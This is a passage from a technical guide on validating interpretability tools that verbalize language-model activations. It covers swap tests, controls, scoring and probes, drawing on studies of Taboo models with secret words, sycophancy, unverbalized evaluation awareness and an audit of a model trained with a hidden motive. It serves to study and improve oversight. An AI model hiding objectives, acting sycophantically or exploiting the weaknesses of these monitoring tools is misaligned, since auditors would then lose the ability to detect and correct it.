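5. Repeat the swap in the other direction. An explainer that simply favours "cloud" will pass in one direction only.

A changed answer proves little by itself. An explainer that samples its words at random may give different answers in two runs on the same activation. The answer may also change because of something in the donor unrelated to the question, such as its topic or language.

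*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a control for the second problem. The experiment swapped activations inside a language model while it stated how confident it was in an answer. Each of 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence cases received activations from both high-confidence and low-confidence donors. Any foreign activation may disturb the model, but a swap between two high-confidence cases keeps the level of confidence the same. The difference between swaps within a confidence level and swaps across levels therefore isolates the effect of confidence. The experiment also matched donors to the original cases on the length of the question and answer.

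For an explainer, the control is a donor activation with the same right answer, such as one from a second target whose secret word is also "moon". Suppose an explainer changes its answer in 40% of swaps where the right answers differ. If it also changes its answer in 35% of swaps where they match, only 5 percentage points reflect what the question asks about.

An explainer should change its answer when relevant information changes and keep it when something irrelevant does. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) calls these properties sensitivity and invariance, and measures both in a system that explains the emotion on a face by naming facial movements. The researchers removed one movement at a time from the system's internal representation. A language component trained to name the movements left the removed movement out of its explanation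 only 6% of the time, because it relied on which movements usually occur together. A component that always wrote the same explanation would have perfect invariance, so neither measure is informative without the other.

An unchanged answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer et al.) reports that explainers based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original Activation Oracle scored 0.50 accuracy, no better than chance. But 83% of the time, it gave "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No" for a sycophantic item than for an ordinary one. Such an explainer may answer "No" both before and after a swap even though the new activation has changed the probabilities considerably, so step 4 records them.

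### Donors from other texts

The choice of donor determines what a correct change in the answer can show. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most strict.

| Source of the new activation | What could still explain a correct change |
|---|---|
| A different text | The explainer recovers the text and answers from it |
| The same words after a different earlier passage | The explainer recovers the earlier passage |
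| A differently fine-tuned model that reads the same text | The explainer detects a permanent trace of the fine-tuning, whatever the model is computing at that moment |
| The original activation plus a known vector | The explainer detects what researchers added but might miss what a model produces itself |

Replacing each item's activation with one from a random donor item tests whether the answers depend on the activations at all. If every item in a test set has the same question, the researcher can shift the activations by one place, so that each item receives the next one's activation, and score the answers against both the original labels and the donors' labels. If the explainer is using the activations, accuracy against the original labels should fall to about what the question prior would give, while accuracy against the donors' labels should match the accuracy before the shift. In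 the arithmetic experiment described earlier, an explainer effectively failed this test by answering "the number 10" for four different problems.

Some tools receive the target's text as well as its activations, so the text has to stay fixed during the swap. One example is Concept Lens, presented in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026). Given an unfinished sentence that should end with the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, it should report the concept "black hole", which the prompt never names. The target model first generates candidate phrases from the prompt and from single-word clues in the activation. Concept Lens then ranks the candidates by how well each one's vector matches the activation. A correct phrase might therefore come more from the prompt than from the activation.

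Gong and colleagues paired prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts. They pooled the candidates from both prompts, at most 50 in total, and changed only the activation. With the prompt's own activation, the correct phrase was among the top ten candidates for 61 to 88% of prompts, depending on the model. With the activation from the other prompt in the pair, this fell to 1 to 11%. In 86 to 98% of pairs, each activation favoured its own concept over the other.

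The second stage clearly depends on the activation. The percentages are less general than they look, because they cover only the pairs in which the first stage found both correct phrases, 98 to 204 out of 1,200 per model. The two prompts in a pair also describe different things, so a tool could pass by recovering the description from the activation and inferring "black hole" from it, even if the target never made that inference.

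### The same words after a different beginning

Activations also carry information about earlier text, so researchers can keep the probed tokens identical and change only the text before them. If the answer changes correctly, the explainer can't have copied it from the probed tokens.

Jakkli and colleagues used this design in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. For example, one problem gives a swimming pool's length and width in the complete version, but only its floor area in the incomplete one. The target, Qwen3-32B, reasoned about both versions. From its reasoning, they took 54 short passages that do not reveal which version it had read, such as "That means we only need to". They then asked the explainer whether the target was missing information.

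| Problem the target read | Words at the probed tokens | Explainer reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the run on the complete problem | 57% |

The first and third rows have the same words at the probed tokens but come from different problems. The explainer gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information more often in the second row, but the words also differed there, which may explain the increase. It also reported missing information in most cases where nothing was missing, and it never identified the missing fact, though the summary at the top of the post gives 1 correct case out of 54.

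These results suggest that the explainer based its verdict mainly on the words, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the activations over a few neutral words may not encode that a fact is missing, in which case no explainer could have passed. A probe trained to distinguish the first condition from the third would help test this. Second, the activations may have changed the probability of "yes" without changing the verdict, as in the sycophancy test.

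Jakkli and colleagues ran another test on cases where the explainer had correctly identified why the target was about to backtrack. They edited the target's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to backtrack and kept the probed tokens the same. Many edits were unusable because the target no longer backtracked or did so for a reason unrelated to the edit. In the 15 cases they report, the explainer gave the new reason 8 times, repeated its old answer 5 times and gave a different, wrong reason twice.

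In all 8 successes, the answer repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens. In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original run it used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the explainer mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited run it checked only the last digit, and the explainer described the target as uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". The probed tokens were ". Wait," in both runs, but in the edited run the sentence before them ended with "units digit".

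The explainer did use the activations, since the visible prompt was the same before and after the edit. But a person reading the transcript would have found the same keyword, so the test doesn't show that the explainer found anything beyond the text. A stricter version would leave a stretch of identical text between the edit and the probed tokens. Researchers could choose its length by asking the explainer for earlier and earlier words until it can no longer recover them. They could also reword the earlier step without changing the reason for backtracking, as the same-answer control.

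Bauer and colleagues made this design part of AObench, a suite of 11 tests for Activation Oracles. The test, called "Activation Sensitivity" or "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the explainer activations from exactly the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ in a meaningful way. Bauer and colleagues consider it one of their most promising tests and report a significant improvement on it with their new training method. (They also tried using a swap test as a reward during training.)

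As described, the test requires answers to differ but not to be correct, so an explainer could do well by inventing a new detail for every activation. The new training also made explainers more specific, and specific answers differ more often than vague ones, so part of the improvement may come from the change in style. An explainer may also read both activations correctly and still fail because its answers are vague enough to fit both contexts. Researchers can detect this problem by swapping the finished answers and asking a reader to match them to their sources.

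In this design, even when the answer changes correctly, the explainer may have just reconstructed the earlier passage from the activation and found the difference between the two cases there. To rule this out, the entire text has to be the same in both cases.

### The same text in differently trained models

If two models read the same text but have different weights, a correct change in the answer must come from the weights. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues made three Taboo models from each of four base models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave every Taboo model the same four prompts, which ask for the secret without containing any of the three words. A natural language autoencoder trained only on the base model then described the activation at every token.

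The table covers the tokens whose text was identical for all three words. It shows how often a description contained the model's own secret word and how often it contained either of the other two.

| Base model | Own word | One of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

For example, at one token of one prompt, the descriptions mentioned trivia about the moon for the first Gemma-3-12B model, word associations with "ship" for the second, and vocabulary about snow, ice and weather for the third. The autoencoder's knowledge can't explain the difference, because it was never trained on any of these models. The right-hand column is the control, which shows whether 12% is a lot or the autoencoder often mentions the moon anyway.

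With more secret words, the same control becomes a table with one row for each fine-tuned model and one column for each word. Correct mentions lie on the diagonal and wrong ones off it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made such tables in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* for 20 Taboo models from each of the same four base models. They subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text and had the autoencoder describe the difference. The prompts were everyday requests, such as planning a birthday party, that gave no hint of a secret.

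Most wrong words rarely appeared in the explanations. But for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models with some other secret word, and "song" was also common across models. In this count, each explanation combines four sampled descriptions and counts as mentioning a word if any of the four contains it, which raises the figures for both right and wrong words.

The table lets us compare each correct answer with how often the same word appears in the explanations for other models. "Book" appears in 40% of those explanations, so even if every explanation for the "book" model contained it, the rate would be only 2.5 times as high. For a word that appears in 1% of the explanations for other models, the same perfect score would give a ratio of 100. On the diagonal alone, "book" looks like one of the autoencoder's best results. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore recommend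 comparing the explanation of one fine-tuned model with those of others before interpreting it.

They also used the table to check whether an autoencoder that they had trained further with a reward for naming the secret word had only learned to mention more nouns. On seven Qwen models not used in this training, mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while wrong mentions mostly stayed below 2%, so most of the improvement was genuine. The training stopped the autoencoder from tending to mention "leaf" for every model, but it began to mention "snow" more, including 12.6% of the time for one model with a different secret word. For Gemma-3-12B, mentions of the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

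The same approach works when the answer is a topic rather than one word. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to have particular quirks, grouped into families such as MilitarySubmarine and ItalianFood. An Activation Oracle describes how each model's activations differ from those of a reference model, and a judge decides whether the description matches the quirk. The paper estimates how often matches occur by accident by applying each family's judge to descriptions of models from other families. At one layer, 2.7 to 6.4% of these descriptions matched, almost all of them on a single prompt about a future with intelligent machines. At a deeper layer, none did. A detection rate of 5% would therefore be little evidence that the oracle had detected the quirk at the first layer, but some evidence at the deeper one.

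Success in this design shows that the explainer can detect what fine-tuning did to a model, but not that it can tell what the model is doing at a given moment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret words most often from tokens that precede the user's message. A language model processes text in order, so the activations at these tokens are the same whatever the user writes. They evidently carry a constant trace of the secret word. An answer of "moon" is therefore good evidence that the target was trained on that word, but weaker evidence that it is using the word in its current reply.

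A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the explainer may be at fault even when the activation contains the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes explainers trained on activations from Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B, each of which has a secret word. For one group of models, explainers trained on a model with the same secret word as the model being tested named the word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for explainers trained on a model with a different secret word and 94% for an explainer trained on the unmodified Qwen3-8B.

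The researchers then fine-tuned a target on two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", and gave the same activations from it to different explainers. The explainer trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the explainer trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. Someone who tried only the first explainer might have concluded that the target's activations held little information about "leaf". It is therefore worth trying a second explainer with different training before treating a failed swap as evidence about the target.

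### Adding a known vector in rising amounts

Instead of looking for a donor, a researcher can make one. Let v be a vector that represents a concept, such as pirates, and let the new activation be

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The text, the question and the target stay the same. As α rises from zero, an explainer that reads the activation should become steadily more likely to mention pirates. A gradual rise is harder to attribute to accident than a single changed answer is. It also shows how strong a signal has to be before the explainer detects it.

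The pirate experiment mentioned earlier had this form. Jakkli and colleagues added the vector at strengths from 0 to 1 while the target wrote its reply, and asked the explainer five questions at each strength. At 0.15, the explainer detected the pirates but a reader of the reply did not. At 0.5, the target wrote like a pirate ("Ahoy, matey!"), so a reader would have noticed too. At 1.0, the target wrote nothing but the digit 4, and the explainer returned empty answers. Only the low strengths can show that an explainer detects something the text doesn't reveal.

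A vector added while the target is writing also affects everything the target computes afterwards. To test the explainer alone, researchers can add the vector to a saved activation instead. With an Activation Oracle, they then have to allow for the rescaling step, which discards the activation's length and keeps only its direction. If v is at right angles to h, and r is the length of αv divided by the length of h, the cosine of the angle between h′ and v is

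r / √(1 + r²)

This equals 0.15 for r = 0.15, 0.45 for r = 0.5, 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.89 for r = 2. At low strengths, doubling α nearly doubles the share of the signal that points towards the concept, but at high strengths it changes that share little. It is therefore not a sign of a fault if the explainer's answers level off at high strengths.

Adding any large vector may change an answer, so this test needs a control too. Gong and colleagues used one in an experiment that changed the target's own answers. They removed the vector for one concept from the target's activations, added the vector for another, and checked whether the second concept's answer replaced the original among the ten most likely next tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B and one version of their tool, this happened in 38.2% of trials. Adding the new vector alone worked in 22.2%, removing the old one alone in 1.7%, and adding a random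 vector of matching size in 1.6%. In a test of an explainer, adding a random vector would measure how often the answer changes merely because something was added.

As a further check, Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted the activations of three words from an analogy, as in king − man + woman, and had the autoencoder describe the result. With activations taken at the token of the word itself, the descriptions contained the fourth word of the analogy ("queen") 80 to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. The combination still produced the fourth word 77 to 82% of the time in analogies where descriptions of the third word never mentioned it, which makes it less likely that the fourth word came from the third alone, as "Iraq" might from "Baghdad". No text produced the combined activations, so the autoencoder had no original text to recover. It could still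 have identified the added words and completed the analogy from its own knowledge, but descriptions that mentioned neither added word contained the fourth word even more often, 91 to 95% of the time.

In all of these tests, researchers chose the concept and inserted it into the activation. A state that the target model computes on its own may be fainter, or may have no single direction that an explainer has learned to name. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that tests on fine-tuned models have the same limitation, since narrow fine-tuning may amount to adding a large constant vector to the activations. That would explain why Activation Oracles can find secret words and a faint pirate concept, yet fail to detect that a model lacks a fact it needs. This possible limitation is also a reason not to give good results on Taboo models more weight than a failure on the missing-information test, which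 is closer to what an auditor would ask about an ordinary model.

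## Scoring open-ended answers that would fit almost any activation

Answers about a secret word are easy to score, because they either contain the word or don't. Auditors more often ask open-ended questions, such as what a model is unsure about or why it is about to change its approach. An explainer can answer these correctly without using the activation by saying something general enough to be true of most inputs.

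### Vague answers and why judges accept them

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues measured how common such answers are. They used an Activation Oracle to probe 33 pieces of reasoning by Qwen3-32B, on subjects from geometry to physics, a total of 77 times. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic.

In one case, the target had just finished a long sum and written that the result seemed correct. When Jakkli and colleagues asked what the target was uncertain about, the oracle answered "the accuracy of its initial calculation", which fits most arithmetic. In another, the target was working on a puzzle about people who lie or tell the truth, and the oracle answered "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions", which fits most logic puzzles.

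A judge who reads the transcript alongside these answers will tend to mark them correct. The target did go on to check its sum, so nothing in the transcript contradicts the first answer. The judge also knows which step was in doubt and can easily read that knowledge into the answer. Denamganaï argues that checking for truth is not enough because anything that follows from a true statement is also true. The true statements about any activation therefore include empty ones such as "the model is processing text", and an explainer can get a perfect score for truth by giving only such statements.

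Denamganaï therefore proposes measuring how much an answer rules out. If μ(c) is the share of activations for which the answer c is true, its informativeness is

I(c) = −log μ(c)

With logarithms to base 2, an answer that is true of every activation carries 0 bits, one true of half of them carries 1 bit, and one true of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. The score depends on which texts the activations come from. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" rules out a lot if the other texts are recipes and news reports, but almost nothing if they are all arithmetic problems. An explainer that gives this answer could therefore pass a swap test when the donor text is a recipe but fail when it is another arithmetic problem.

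Rewarding truth during training can make answers vaguer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used a language model to reward an autoencoder for verifiably true claims and penalise it for false ones. Doing this only for the last 50 training steps made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

A wrong answer can also be more informative than a vague one. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, some of them identical, the oracle answered that the target was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". A judge would mark this wrong because the word appears nowhere in the problem. But counting the arrangements of a word with repeated letters uses much the same mathematics as the plate problem, so the answer is more informative than a remark about uncertain calculations. Other invented details are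 less closely related to the problem, such as the fish in a pond that the oracle included in its answer on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan.

### Checking the claims, then testing the answer on a reader

Scoring an open-ended answer therefore requires measuring both whether its claims are true and how much it reveals. Lek and colleagues use a different judge for each and restrict what each judge sees. The following procedure is based on theirs.

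1. Split the answer into separate claims, each of which could be true or false by itself. "The text is an interview with a French chemist" contains at least three, about the kind of text, the person's nationality and the person's profession.

2. Give a judge the source text and the claims. The judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and has to quote the source for the first two labels. Lek and colleagues count reasonable inferences from the text as supported. They leave out claims about text still to come and about the target's hidden computation, because the source can't settle them.

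3. Report the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and the share of the answer's tokens that these claims take up. Report the number of claims as well. An answer that makes one safe claim has a perfect record.

4. Give the answer, without the source, to a reader that took no part in training the explainer. The reader has to pick the right source or its continuation from several candidates, or answer a question about the source.

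5. Repeat step 4 without any answer from the explainer, and again with the explainer's answer about a different source. The first run shows what the reader can guess, and the second shows whether any fluent answer would have done as well.

The candidates in step 4 should resemble the inputs that an auditor would need to tell apart. Suppose half of an explainer's answers are generic and the other half identify their source perfectly. With ten arithmetic problems as candidates, a reader would be right about 55% of the time, because they would always match the specific answers correctly and would match the generic ones correctly one time in ten. If the candidates were one arithmetic problem and nine recipes, the generic answers would also be enough to identify the source, and the score would be close to 100%.

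The reader has to be independent because an explainer and a model trained with it can develop private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) showed this with small autoencoders trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation is known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. Changing this wording affected the reconstruction 53 to 89% of the time, depending on the case. With a reconstructor that had never trained on the verbalizer's outputs, the rate fell to between 8 and 23%, while true wording kept its effect. The descriptions would have misled a human reader, although they worked well as messages between the two models.

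### The right explanation against one for a similar text

To rule out success from the topic alone, Lek and colleagues use the comparison between closely related texts mentioned earlier. In the example of who lent whom a book, write y for the right answer to the first text ("Alice"), z for the explanation of that text's activation, and z′ for the explanation of the activation from the other text, in which Bob is the lender. The score is the log-probability ratio

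log [ p(y | z) / p(y | z′) ]

where p is the probability that the reader gives to an answer. If both explanations say only that somebody lent a book, the reader gives Alice 50% each time, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If the explanations point to the lender clearly enough for the reader to give the right person 80%, Alice gets 80% with z and 20% with z′. The ratio is then 4, and the score is 1.39 (using natural logarithms).

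Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs of similarly worded texts from twelve datasets. For each pair, they wrote a question whose correct answer differs between the two texts. They ran every question with the two answer options in both orders.

The score has two parts, which are how much the matching explanation raises the reader's probability and how much the mismatched explanation lowers it, each compared with no explanation. In the example, the reader gives Alice 50% without an explanation. The matching explanation raises this to 80%, a factor of 1.6, and the mismatched explanation lowers it to 20%, a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the two factors gives 4. In the experiments, most of the score came from the mismatched explanation. Late in training, it contributed 0.91 to 1.86, while the matching explanation contributed 0.31 to 0.49.

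The imbalance in these figures is mostly arithmetic, so it isn't good evidence that the explanations mislead more than they inform. With two possible answers, the right explanation can at most raise the probability from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.69 to its logarithm, whereas the wrong explanation can lower the logarithm without limit. Converted back into probabilities as geometric means, the right answer got about 68 to 82% with the matching explanation and 8 to 20% with the other one. A few very confident readings can still dominate an average of logarithms, so it helps to report how often the matching explanation gave the higher probability.

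### Useful explanations made mostly of false details

The table shows how the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for openly available models scored on the continuation test described earlier and on the claim check. All figures are percentages, and guessing among the ten continuations would score 10%.

| Target model | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation in such claims |
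|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The explanations clearly depend on the activations, but more than three quarters of their claims have no support in the text. An explanation can therefore pass a swap test even when the verbalizer filled in most of the details from common language patterns, so passing doesn't make its individual sentences trustworthy.

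One example shows how both results can be true. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation describes the text as giving somebody's "actual full name", but gives that name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but a reader could still tell that the passage is about a person's real name, which is probably enough to pick the right continuation out of ten. The verbalizer seems to have recovered the kind of detail that belongs there and then invented the detail itself.

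These rates can be misleading because the judge compares claims only with the text, and a claim can be missing from the text but true of the target. If an explanation of a Taboo model's activation said that the text was about the moon, this check would count it as a confabulation, even though "moon" is what an auditor wants to find. For targets with a known secret, the judge should also have a list of what researchers trained into the target.

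Researchers also disagree on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their autoencoders for Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported content increased by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and different judges, which may explain the difference. Neither found the decrease that one might expect if false claims made reconstruction harder. (With a different training objective, called Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues prevented most of the increase.)

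### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description can be specific to an activation without explaining it well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough to pick them out without knowing what the suspect did.

The main example is an invented explanation with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps a reconstructor find the activation. The second part describes what the activation does, and may add nothing to the reconstruction. If someone replaced the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector, regardless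 of whether the account was true.

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes a tool much like a natural language autoencoder. For each of 1,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, Chalnev generated a description, converted it back into a vector and ranked the 1,000 original activations by how close they were to that vector. The correct original was the closest 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the two halves of the tool work together.

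The descriptions were often wrong. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" was of Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also left out information that the activations held. A probe on the last token's activation correctly identified the gender of the person in a short biography 81.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a language model that read the descriptions.

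Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the explanations of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each one to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This figure is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the whole explanation but collapsed when the content words were masked, so it depended mostly on the explanation's general meaning.

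Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor, converting two competing descriptions into vectors and choosing the one closer to the real activation. This method chose the autoencoder's own description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with a copy that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". With 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that second figure runs from 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be 50%. The reconstructor was far more sensitive to wording than to accuracy. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by 0.06 degrees, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

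However, Denamganaï had to assume that the autoencoder's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted. If many of the original claims were false, many comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect test of truth would not have favored the original. The result still shows that the reconstructor is a poor check on single claims, but it may exaggerate how poor. A better version would check the original claims against the conversation and keep only the true ones.

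Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found that autoencoders trained from different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their explanations differed in plausibility. Quite different descriptions of the same activations can therefore get good reconstruction scores.

### What defenders of these tools reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed natural language autoencoders, acknowledge many of these problems. They write that nothing in the training objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Anthropic advises users to read explanations for their themes, check details against the transcript, and look for independent evidence before trusting a finding.

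Their analysis of confabulation supports this advice. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text, like the unmentioned king in the earlier example. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

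A theme in an explanation fits more activations than a detail does, which makes it more reliable but also less informative. A generic claim will also recur across tokens simply because it fits all of them. Before trusting a recurring theme, an auditor should check how often it appears in explanations of unrelated texts.

A stronger reply comes from experiments that edit an explanation and use the result to change the target's output. In one experiment, the target, Claude Opus 4.6, was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the target's activation. About half the time, the target then wrote a line that fitted the edit. In a second experiment, the system prompt gave a reward for even numbers while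 the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made the target give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these words correspond to something in the activation that influences the output, but they dispute that the experiments establish what it is. The activation might encode a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit would change the target's behaviour in each case. They raise the same objection to evidence that autoencoders detect a model's suspicion of being tested, because an activation that encodes how artificial the prompt looks would also differ between tests and ordinary use.

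The tools have had some success in audits. Anthropic gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data that had produced the motive, auditors with a natural language autoencoder discovered it 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. A false lead in such an audit wastes some time, but a single true lead can be enough to uncover the motive. An explanation full of invented details may therefore help auditors decide where to look and still be poor evidence for a specific claim about the model.

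Šekrst and Geld point out that independent confirmation is hardest when a production model may be hiding an objective, which is also when it matters most, because nobody knows the true answer. They suggest reporting what identifies an activation separately from what an explanation says the activation does, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until someone tests it. The report should also give the error rate on checkable claims next to the explanation, as a minimum estimate of the error rate on claims that can't be checked.

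The proposed test applies the editing method to the disputed sentence. An auditor changes "the model intends to mislead the grader" to an innocent alternative and reconstructs a vector from each version. If the two vectors are nearly identical, the reconstruction score does not support the sentence. If they differ, the auditor adds the difference to the target's activation and checks whether the target misleads the grader less often.

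## Finding out why an answer does not follow the activations

An explainer can fail a swap test, or score no better than a baseline, without ignoring the activations. The activation may never have held the answer. The explainer may have failed to pick it up, or may have picked it up and still given its usual answer. These failures look the same in the test results but call for different responses.

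| Question | Check | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information in the activation? | Train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the activation | Try other layers, tokens and prompts before blaming the explainer |
| Does it survive inside the explainer? | Train the same kind of classifier on the explainer's own vectors | Change how the explainer receives activations, or what it trains on |
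| Does it reach the answer? | Compare the right answer's probability across activations, even where another answer wins | Move the threshold, or try an explainer with different training |

The second check is the hardest because it requires access to the explainer's internals, so it makes sense to try the other two first.

### Looking for the information in the activation

The usual tool for the first check is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score w · h + b. Training sets w and b using activations with known labels. A probe has no general knowledge and doesn't receive the question, so it can't guess as an explainer can, but it can memorise its training data.

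Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict those. A probe can learn the random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

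| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on real tags. But the large network memorises random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

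In a test of an explainer, the random labels have to be assigned according to whatever the probe might memorise, such as which model an activation came from. Suppose 20 fine-tuned models supply 100 activations each. Giving all 100 activations from a model the same random label lets us check whether the probe is just recognising the model. If every activation had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new activations, so the control would be uninformative.

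The probe also needs a test on examples unrelated to its training data. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects an earlier version of the paper that lacked such a test. Kirin's probe used a language model's activations to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, and the first version reported 84.5% accuracy. Each pair of replies supplied two rows of data, the difference between the two activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. For many pairs, a random split put one row in the training set and the other in the test set. When Kirin kept both rows in the same set and fixed some smaller errors, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

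A second probe, which labelled single replies, scored 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It tended to give a test reply the label of that reply's partner in the training data, and partners always had opposite labels. In the missing-information test described earlier, the 54 passages came from 25 problems, so a probe should be trained on some of the problems and tested on the others.

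In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues compared an explainer with a probe on a test for sycophancy. They used everyday moral dilemmas from the Scruples collection on which Qwen3-32B chose answer A without a hint but switched to B when the user hinted at preferring B. Its written reasoning then defended B without mentioning the hint. The test set had 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without.

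They reported the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a sycophantic example and s⁻ is the score of an ordinary one. Scores unrelated to the labels give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

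The probe reached 0.77. The Activation Oracle reached 0.60 with activations from the target's whole turn. (The post's summary puts its sycophancy score at around 0.55, which in the main text is the score for predicting whether the target would answer A or B.)

These figures are too weak to show that the activations held the information and the explainer missed it. Jakkli and colleagues tested the probe on its own training data and warn that 0.77 is probably too high. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and when there are more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. The explainer's AUC of 0.60 is also uncertain, because with 10 examples in each group its standard error is about 0.13. The true value could be 0.5 or 0.77.

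The labels are also ambiguous. Every sycophantic example had a hint in the prompt and ended in B, and every other example had no hint and ended in A. A probe that detected the hint, or the letter B, would score as well as one that detected sycophancy. A better test would include cases where the user hinted at B and the target still chose A. It would also use some of the roughly 200 collected prompts to train the probe and the rest to test it.

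*Excess Separability* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by also requiring a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences in the text. An example in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows why. The researchers trained a target to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, and tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. On the reasoning benchmark BBH, one probe had an AUC of 0.93, but the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

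The same study controlled for trying many layers. At the most informative position, just before the target began its reasoning, the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66 over four benchmarks. When 12 neutral directions went through the same choice of layers, the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.69, so the best probe was within the range that neutral directions can reach.

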